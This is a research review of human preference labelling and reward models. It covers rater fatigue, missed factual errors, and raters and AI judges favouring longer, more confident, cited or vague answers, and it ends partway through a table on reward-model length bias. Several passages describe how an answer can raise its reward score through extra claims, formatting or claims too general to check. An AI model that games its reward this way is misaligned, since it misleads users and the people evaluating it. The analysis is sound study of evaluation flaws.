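An error rate of 20% was realistic for the models in the Japanese study, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Of their claims that the evidence could confirm or refute, 21% were false. Spot checks are even less useful for newer systems, such as those in *AgenticFinBench*, because their errors are rarer. If two of an answer's 100 claims are false, checking two claims misses both errors 96% of the time. A rater would have to check about 30 claims to have an even chance of finding at least one error, which would take an hour and a half.

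Several raters can check more claims than one, but developers can lose that benefit when they combine the judgements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three most similar, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. Suppose five raters each check two random claims in the answer with four errors in 20 claims. The chance that at least one rater finds an error is 90%, but the chance that three or more do is only 26%. A rater who catches an error the others missed may look like an outlier, so the filter may discard the best-informed judgement. Filtering raised the dataset's agreement score from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, but raters can also agree because they all missed the same error.

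### Fatigue and settling for good enough

Survey researchers use the term "satisficing" for settling on a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. A rater might satisfice by checking two claims per answer in the morning and none by the afternoon, when they are tired. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in preference labelling.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) provides the most direct measurement of rater fatigue. Five people who chose the better of two answers took 45 seconds per pair, and their score for label quality fell by 0.08 an hour. The score fell by 0.03 an hour for five others who used the paper's own labelling method. Groups of five are too small to show how fast raters tire in general, and at 45 seconds per pair, the first group could hardly have been checking claims even when fresh.

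*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a counterexample. Raters compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest rater, a professional reader, kept a steady pace, and excluding that person changed the overall win rates by at most 1.9 points. Still, a rater can keep a steady pace while paying less attention, and judging a story doesn't require looking up facts.

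The clearer signs of fatigue come from other tasks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, though the trend was clear for only two of the three people. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. Long runs are a typical sign of satisficing, but they can also occur when similar texts happen to appear in a row. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling conversations.

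Raters can speed up without being careless. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting an AI's suggested labels spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each later one. Some of that speed-up may have come from practice, since they spent the same time, 55 seconds, on the items they got right and the ones they got wrong. But people who spent longer on the task overall were more accurate.

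*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) still treats changes in a rater's state as a possibility that developers should audit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* bases its concerns about fatigue largely on research into recommender systems. If fatigue does affect preference labels, it could matter a lot, because a few raters sometimes supply most of the feedback. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that five raters supplied half the feedback for WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web, and that 20 supplied 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data.

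A long answer might also tire a reader before they reach the end. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge whether an AI had reasoned correctly on 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the AI's answers.

| Length of wrong answer | Estimated chance of catching it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
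| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

People did worst with short wrong answers, so more text doesn't always make errors harder to spot. But the three groups used different questions and had only seven wrong answers in total, so a few hard questions may explain the difference. The longest answer had only 150 words. The experiment varied length rather than the number of claims, and the error was always in the conclusion, so nobody had to search a long list of facts for it.

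### What helps raters find errors

Developers could ask for a verdict on each claim instead of on the whole answer, so that raters can't stop after checking two. A milder option is to score accuracy separately, as Wu and Aji did in 2023. Raters still make mistakes when they are asked about every claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online raters judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers one at a time, using web searches. The raters took a little over two minutes per sentence and matched the verdicts of more careful raters 75% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 81%, below the 88% that the researchers' AI fact-checker achieved.

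Finding the evidence seems to be harder than reading it. In the Japanese study, two more annotators received 50 claims with the passages originally used to judge them. Their verdicts and the original one all matched on 94% of the claims. This suggests that developers should give raters the evidence along with the answer.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Raters were right 69% of the time without help and 73% of the time when shown the AI's search results and selected quotations. The quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

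Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made raters rely on it too much. They judged up to 86% of the sentences correctly when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no measurable gain overall.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Practice may explain the improvement in unaided accuracy, but raters also slowed down, from 25 sentences an hour in the first round to about 13. The extra time may have made them more accurate, but it also halved the number of claims they could check in an hour.

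Expert raters should need to look up less. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. But expertise and time don't guarantee a thorough check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT to review code containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. They still caught far fewer bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques. The researchers mainly blamed the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

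CriticGPT also found problems that raters had missed in ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code. The researchers ran it on answers that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped people find problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported one. Some raters may also have believed a critique that was wrong, as happened with the Gemini fact-checker.

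A critique has its own claim volume. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist. They could control the balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized

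A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which contain more real problems and more invented ones. A rater who receives a long critique has to check its claims as well as the answer's, and may mark down a correct answer if they accept everything in the critique.

Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, though still more than people working without help. They started from its critique, often deleting some of its comments and less often adding their own. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones would produce the best chatbot, because collecting separate preference data and training a model for each setting was too expensive.

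## Whether human raters choose more claims over true ones

Raters who check only a few claims will miss many false ones, but they might still prefer a short correct answer to a long one with errors. Researchers can test this by planting errors in answers of different lengths.

### Long answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) used 40 questions that needed no special knowledge, such as how best to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, which the researchers edited by hand where necessary. Eight of the answers combined two lengths, about 50 or 100 words, with four levels of accuracy: no errors, one minor error, about three minor errors, or about three major ones. Minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers. Major ones were false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. The other four answers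 had spelling or grammar mistakes.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people, all with at least a master's degree, attended two tutorials and then judged 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji call this group experts.

The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An answer rated D points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) against it, with a tie counting as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. The table shows each 100-word answer's expected score against the 50-word answer with no errors, calculated from these ratings.

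| 100-word answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| One minor error | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| About three minor errors | 59% | 49% | 65% |
| About three major errors | 58% | 31% | 21% |

The crowd workers slightly preferred an answer with three major errors to a correct answer half as long. The experts clearly did not prefer the longer answer, but they were indifferent between the two when the errors were minor. The experts' figures are rough because some versions appeared in only about 28 of the comparisons they judged.

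These ratings also give an estimate of how much an answer gains from false claims. Among the crowd, 50 more words of correct text raised an answer's rating by 0.70 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Adding 50 words and three major errors still raised it by 0.32 points, a little under half as much, which suggests that the crowd was partly fooled. Among the experts, the first change raised the rating by 0.77 points and the second lowered it by 0.79.

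Wu and Aji then asked for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Since neither of the correct answers contained an error, they should have scored the same for accuracy. Both the crowd and the experts rated the longer one as more accurate, with expected scores of 63% and 69%. The crowd even rated the 100-word answer with three major errors as more accurate than the correct 50-word one, by about 60% to 40%. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that raters misjudged the facts and didn't just value detail over accuracy.

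We can't tell whether length or the number of claims misled the raters. A 100-word answer normally makes about twice as many claims as a 50-word one, and Wu and Aji didn't count claims or test answers that were longer but made no more claims. The raters also had some reason to prefer the longer answers, since the judging criteria included the level of detail.

### Choosing a known falsehood

The crowd workers may have chosen false answers because they didn't notice the errors. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) ruled this out by telling people that one answer in each pair was false. Both answers were ChatGPT replies about an event too recent for the model to know about. One said that ChatGPT might not know, and the other was made up.

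In one experiment, 80 people made five choices each and picked the falsehood 273 times out of 400, or 68%. After each choice, they judged whether a sentence from the reply was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they were wrong. In a version without this question, 71 people picked the falsehood in 70% of 355 choices. However, the paper's breakdown of those 355 choices by gender reverses the totals for the two answers, so the result from the 400 choices is more reliable.

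The 68% would be well above half even if each of the 80 people had made the same choice all five times, so that their choices counted as only one piece of evidence per person. The result is also very different from what these people said they wanted. On a five-point scale, they rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 on average, and the importance of it providing information even if incorrect at 1.25.

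The made-up reply probably contained more claims about the event than the admission of ignorance, but it also sounded more confident and looked more like an answer. The researchers didn't match the replies on any of these features, so any of them could explain the preference.

People who knowingly choose a false answer haven't been fooled, but their choice has the same effect on a reward model, because the model is trained only on which answer they chose. An admission of ignorance is also an extreme case of a short answer, so someone who prefers a falsehood to no information might still prefer five true claims to 20 claims that include errors.

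Two other experiments in the paper suggest that people care more about accuracy when they need it for a task. People chose between two versions of each answer, one with true sentences in bold and false ones crossed out, and one with no marks. They chose the unmarked version in 60% of 370 choices when they only had to say which they liked better, and in 51% of 375 when they also had to answer a question about the facts. Having to answer a question made almost no difference to how often people preferred a falsehood to an answer that admitted not knowing.

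### Long explanations and confident wording

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, the false answers were the confident ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length and confidence separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with none. Each answer also stated the model's confidence as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Different people saw the same answer with different explanations.

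People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people who had read long explanations had given the right one the higher probability 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had read no explanation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models' internal probabilities gave 75% to 78%.

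Confident wording also had a large effect, but it can't explain the effect of length, because each length appeared about equally often with each level of confidence. As in Wu and Aji's experiment, the long explanations presumably made more claims, but nobody counted them. Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in one answer at a time, so their result doesn't show how often a rater would choose the longer of two.

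Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, make the best case that the problem is confident wording. They asked models to write either cautiously or assertively, had crowd workers mark factual errors, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The workers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and missed more in the assertive answers. The workers also thought the cautious answers had more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

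Another group of workers rated how assertive each answer was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

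Assertive wording could explain why people chose confident falsehoods in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. It is less likely to explain the effect of length in Wu and Aji's experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the long and short answers without being told to change its tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that their cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual statements, so their workers may have been reacting to the number of claims as well as the tone.

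### Programmers who could test the answers

Raters should be harder to mislead when they can test an answer. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) describes a study in which 12 programmers compared answers from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, with human answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. The programmers could search the web and run code. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and completed five on average.

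The programmers preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time. This is evidence against a strong preference for length, because ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer on average across the 517 questions from which these eight came. The programmers rated the two kinds of answer as about equally comprehensive, but the human ones as more correct, concise and useful.

The programmers failed to spot 39% of the incorrect answers. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so a programmer choosing among them at random would have picked a wrong one about 62% of the time. With so few comparisons, the difference between 62% and 77% could easily be due to chance.

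Seven of the 12 programmers said that comprehensive, easy-to-read answers with logical explanations had led them to believe something false. The number of claims may have contributed to this, but the ChatGPT answers also differed in tone, structure and politeness, and the programmers could usually tell which answer was ChatGPT's. The researchers did not vary any of these features themselves.

### Votes for answers with citations

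Experiments with planted errors are small because someone has to write and check every answer. Public voting sites offer far more data on what people choose, though nobody controls what the answers contain. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and saw answers from two anonymous models with web search. To find out which features went with winning, the researchers added them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

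P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d)

Here, s(A) and s(B) are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, and d is the difference between the answers in some feature, such as length. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A coefficient of zero means the feature doesn't help predict the vote once we know which models wrote the answers.

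For citations, the researchers used a language model to split answers into claims, open the web page cited for each claim, and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They counted each kind of claim-citation pair. Supporting pairs had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit ahead on either kind of pair has a 57% chance of winning, since sigmoid(0.29) and sigmoid(0.27) are both about 0.57. The researchers rescaled the differences to make them comparable, so one unit does not mean one extra citation.

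Contradicting pairs had no significant effect. But the citation analysis covered only about 800 conversations, because opening and checking the pages was expensive, and a sample that small could miss a modest penalty for contradictions.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, so they do not establish that voters value a citation equally whether or not it supports the claim. Models that searched more widely also cited more sources, and voters may have liked the better information rather than the citations themselves. For example, the version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that retrieved more web content won 64% of its comparisons, against 58% for the version that retrieved less.

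Counting pairs also mixes up the effects of claims and citations, because every pair contains a claim. An answer with more irrelevant pairs therefore makes more cited claims. Voters who never looked at the links but liked answers with more claims would produce roughly the same coefficients. The claims may also have been true, since a link to the wrong page doesn't make a claim false. The result is good evidence that voters did little to reward accurate citation, but weaker evidence that they chose false claims.

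### Researchers vote differently

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Most of the analysis uses votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models wrote their answers from the same 30 passages from papers. The site removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points so that it wouldn't influence the votes.

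| Coefficient | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

Length mattered less than half as much to the researchers, and the number of citations hardly mattered. They also rewarded supporting citations about as much as they penalized irrelevant or contradicting ones. The last row isn't a perfect comparison because SciArena counted those last two kinds together, so contradictions could account for some of the penalty.

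The researchers who voted still valued detail. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes on the top-ranked model, o3, and attributed its success partly to fuller explanations of the cited papers and more comprehensive coverage. Answers that lost or that voters called bad often conflicted with the cited papers, and often lacked detail.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes with more controls, so their results are a second look at the same evidence. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between groups, in this case the models that wrote the answers, the subjects and the types of question. They also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

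diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper give 0.

The researchers preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.3), while the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. The estimate for the number of citations holds diversity fixed, so the penalty probably applies mainly to answers that cite the same papers repeatedly. Citing a new paper increases both number and diversity, so the two effects partly cancel out.

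Length had a positive coefficient in the original analysis but no significant effect in this one, possibly because Hou and colleagues also measured how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer. An increase of one standard deviation in this unique content raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 4.2 points. Longer answers usually have more unique content, so the original length coefficient may have reflected a preference for additional information, though nobody measured whether that information was true.

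### AI judges on the same votes

Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs of answers. One of them, Skywork, had special training for comparing answers. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of being chosen rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Feature | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
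|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 (n.s.) | −0.4 (n.s.) | −12.8 |
| Length | −1.2 (n.s.) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

Three of the four judges strongly preferred longer answers, and all four rewarded unique content at least twice as much as the researchers did. Telling the judges to ignore length left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged. The fourth judge, Skywork, had no preference for length but penalized extra citations much more than the researchers did.

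The judges could not open the cited papers, so they had to rely on what the citations looked like. In a separate test, Hou and colleagues changed the reference lists and left the answers alone. Scrambled titles and wrong publication years made all four judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the links so that each title had the wrong one reduced their likelihood of choosing it by only 2 to 4 points. Oddly, the judges penalized a wrong past year more than a future year.

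### What could explain the difference

Expertise is a likely explanation for the gap between Search Arena and SciArena, since researchers know more about their subjects and are used to reading citations critically. Wu and Aji's results support this explanation, as their more educated and better-trained raters penalized major errors far more than the crowd did. But both groups of experts had training that the other raters lacked, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to knowledge.

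Expertise doesn't always remove the preference for length, though. Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, in which 31 annotators with PhD-level training chose between answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An extra standard deviation of length raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 21 points. As in SciArena, the annotators preferred fewer but more varied citations, and they penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

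This large effect of length might be a preference for one of the two models. If one model wrote longer answers and the annotators liked them for some other reason, length would appear to matter more than it did. Hou and colleagues could separate the effect of length from that of the model in SciArena because 23 models competed, but they could not do so for ResearchQA with only two models and 169 comparisons.

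Raters may have differed in how willing and able they were to read the cited sources. A researcher may already know a cited paper and notice at once that it is about something else, whereas a member of the public would have to read an unfamiliar web page. Access to the sources can't explain why the two groups of researchers differed on length, since both could look up the cited papers. It isn't an obvious explanation for Search Arena either, because voters could usually open the web pages cited in the answers.

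The effect of length also depends on the type of question. In Search Arena, the length coefficient was 0.156 for simple factual questions, less than half the figure for all questions. People who want a date or a name have little use for a long answer. But if the type of question were the main reason for the difference between the sites, length should have mattered more in SciArena, because its voters mostly asked for explanations, overviews of a field and accounts of open problems, which usually call for longer answers.

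Some of the difference probably comes from how the sites worked. SciArena's models wrote from the same passages, while Search Arena's models searched for themselves, so a high number of citations was more likely to reflect better research in Search Arena. The choice of statistical controls also matters. In SciArena, the effect of the number of citations changed from slightly positive to negative in Hou and colleagues' own analysis of the votes. They did not analyse Search Arena, so we don't know whether its voters' preference for more citations would remain under the same controls.

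### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the number of claims and their truth independently. The next table compares what each one changed.

| Study | What differed | What could also explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | Length and planted errors | Number of claims rose with length |
| *Fool Me, Fool Me* | Known falsehood or admission of ignorance | Confidence, and whether the reply gave an answer at all |
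| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence | Number of claims rose with length |
| *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* | Human or ChatGPT answer | Accuracy, tone, structure and length |
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertive or cautious wording | Cautious answers made fewer claims |
| Search Arena and SciArena | Nothing set by the researchers | Quality of the model, its search and its information |

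Wu and Aji came closest to testing whether raters choose more claims over true ones, and their design would need only a few changes to do so. An experimenter could start with an answer that makes five true claims and write four longer versions, each adding about 60 words. One version would add five true and useful claims, another five filler claims, and another five false claims. The fourth would add no claims, only a greeting and a restatement of the question. The tone, formatting and citations would stay the same. Raters would then compare each longer version with the original.

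| Extra words contain | If raters reward true and useful claims | If raters reward claim volume | If raters reward length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five true and useful claims | Longer version wins | Longer version wins | Longer version wins |
| Five filler claims | About even | Longer version wins | Longer version wins |
| Five false claims | Original wins | Longer version wins | Longer version wins |
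| No claims | About even | About even | Longer version wins |

The last row would separate the effect of the number of claims from the effect of length, which no existing result can do. The false claims would have to be plausible, because even a hurried rater can reject advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Half of the raters could also receive the evidence for each claim. If false claims stopped helping an answer when raters had the evidence, the main problem would be that claims are hard to check. If they still helped, raters would be choosing answers with more claims even when they could see that some were false, as people did in *Fool Me, Fool Me*.

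Such an experiment would need to be fairly large to measure how completely raters are fooled. Suppose raters prefer the version with true and useful claims to the original 65% of the time, and prefer the version with false claims to the original 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need roughly 1,500 choices for each version, or about 6,000 for all four. That is slightly more than the 5,280 choices Wu and Aji collected from their crowd workers.

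## What reward models and AI judges learn to score

If raters overlook a false claim and choose the answer that contains it, the reward model gets the same signal as if the claim were true.

### How a missed error raises the score

In an invented example, a developer collects 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, the fuller answer makes more claims than the short one and contains one more error. Raters catch the extra error in 20 pairs and choose the short answer in all of them. In the other 80 pairs, they choose the fuller answer 70% of the time.

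| | Pairs | Raters choose the fuller answer | Raters choose the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error missed | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Error caught | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All pairs | 100 | 56 | 44 |

The fuller answers win 56% of the labels, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points. Without the extra error, they would have won 70% and led by 0.85 points. Raters' penalty for the error reduces the lead, but the flawed answer still scores higher than the short one. The short answer would score higher only if raters caught the error more than 29% of the time, since 0.7 × (1 − 0.29) is about 0.5. A rater who checks two random claims out of 20 catches a single error only 10% of the time.

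The lead of 0.24 assumes that the reward model can detect which answers contain the error. Most reward models score an answer without looking anything up, so they may score a wrong date the same as a right one. Suppose the developer adds 100 pairs in which the fuller answer has no extra error, and the reward model can't distinguish these from the original pairs. It will learn a single lead of 0.53 points from the overall win rate of 63%. The flawed answers will then lead by more than twice as much as the raters' choices justify, while the accurate ones will lead by less than they should.

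In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The longer, more detailed answers may have been better, so these results don't prove that the raters or the reward models made a mistake.

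### Information or length

Hu and colleagues also tried to work out what an AI judge rewards when it chooses a longer answer. They proposed that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how varied the content is, given the question. Repeating a sentence adds no information mass, but a false claim can add as much as a true one because entropy doesn't measure truth.

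The main judge was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. It compared altered answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's ordinary answers, so an alteration that made no difference would win 50% of the time. Repeating an ordinary answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%, so this judge clearly didn't reward length alone. Detailed answers won 66% of the time and concise ones 16%.

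In the copying test, Llama 3 8B, a small open model and a weaker judge, chose the copies much more often than GPT-4 did, while the larger 70B version behaved like GPT-4. Copying is also such an obvious fault that a judge could mark it down and still somewhat prefer longer answers in normal cases.

In another test, closer to the case of filler claims, they asked GPT-4 for answers full of trivia and tangents. These lost to the ordinary answers by a wide margin. But the researchers kept the information mass about the same in both, so the trivia probably replaced useful content. We can't tell from this test whether the judge would give extra credit for trivia added to the end of a complete answer.

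Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers of five different lengths and compared each set with the ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average length in words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 21% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 63% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67% |

The longest answers contained the most information but won less often than the 708-word ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which would lower their desirability.

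People preferred detailed answers almost as much as GPT-4 did. When 25 technology professionals and researchers compared the same kinds of answers, they chose the detailed ones 62% of the time and the concise ones 11%. When the competing answer was about as long, the detailed answers' win rate fell to 56% with people and 55% with GPT-4. Matching the lengths removed about half of the detailed answers' lead over 50% with people, and about two thirds of it with GPT-4. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra claims were true, or whether people or GPT-4 would have noticed false ones.

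### Many vague claims or a few specific ones

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for features that reward models score more highly than people do. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user, with 100 questions for each.

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less of it. The researchers compared the two rewrites. This is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any rewrite can make unintended changes to an answer's style.

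Four reward models scored each pair, and a majority vote of three people determined the human preference. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 48% and 21%. Reward models and people favored lists about equally. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of the pairs.

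Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly tended to choose the answer with less of the feature, while the reward model had a stronger tendency to choose the one with more. Two of the five features, jargon and agreement with the user, have little to do with the number of claims.

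Even the length test doesn't separate adding words from adding claims. In the paper's example, the short answer names three benefits of exercise, and the long one adds new claims about types of exercise, a daily duration and a stress hormone.

The vagueness test is more relevant to claim volume because it compared many vague claims with a few specific ones at roughly equal length. In the paper's example about exercise, the specific answer is that exercise reduces the fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, and it starts to explain how. The vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Most of the actual test questions were about language technology research, where an expert would normally want details.

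The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, so they predicted human preferences on this feature no better than chance. The three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers much more often than people did.

Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions required expertise. They agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did on the other four features. But they knew what they were testing and regarded a preference for vague answers as a flaw, so independent experts might have been more forgiving of such answers.

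The vague answers may also not have contained more claims. Nobody counted the claims in either version, and "supports health" is hard to check and barely counts as a claim. If we count only checkable claims, the specific answers may have had more. The test still suggests that a reward model can give an answer credit for covering many topics even when it says little about any of them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. In the example of the 100 pairs, the fuller answer loses no points for an error that nobody can catch, so it keeps its lead of 0.85 points. A model could learn to raise its score by making its claims too general to check.

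However, the reward models' training data doesn't clearly support that explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, length and vagueness correlated with the preferred answer about as much as in the new human comparisons, where people favored both much less than the reward models did. The reward models must have picked up these preferences some other way.

Formatting is one possible explanation. When only one of two answers in the sample was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. In the example of a vague answer that the paper prints most fully, the vague version has eight points with headings, while the specific version is continuous prose. The reward models may have preferred the vague version partly because it looked like a list.

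The researchers reduced the reward models' preference for vagueness by training them on 1,000 more pairs, in which the losing answer had been made vague. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their rate of disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. The same method worked less well for length. The models chose the longer version 15 points less often, which brought them closer to the human rate, but their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

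### Lists, bold text and links

A reward model can learn a formatting preference from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example containing a list from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time when the content was identical. They then added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the list always won, and the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time.

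Reward models probably don't learn to score claim volume quite as easily as lists. The 500 pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and all of them pointed the same way, but in ordinary preference data the answer with more claims sometimes loses.

AI judges can have strong formatting preferences too. For each type of formatting, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that formatting. It chose the version with a list 76% of the time, the one with a link 87%, and the one with bold text 90%. None of these changes adds a claim. If an experiment compares a long answer with a short one and their formatting also differs, a preference for the formatting could be mistaken for a preference for more claims.

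### Reward models that penalize long answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models all learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. Its developers have since released a second generation of reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these, along with a recent model from the research institute AllenAI and an older model called DeBERTa.

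The researchers used school maths problems, which have a definite right answer. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a wrong solution, averaging about 184 words, and a correct one, averaging about 171. The researchers then told the model to make the correct solution much more verbose, which raised its average to about 477 words. Each reward model scored all three solutions. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the result after the researchers applied a correction to each reward model.

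| Reward model | Correct, 171 words | Correct, 477 words | Correct, 477 words, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
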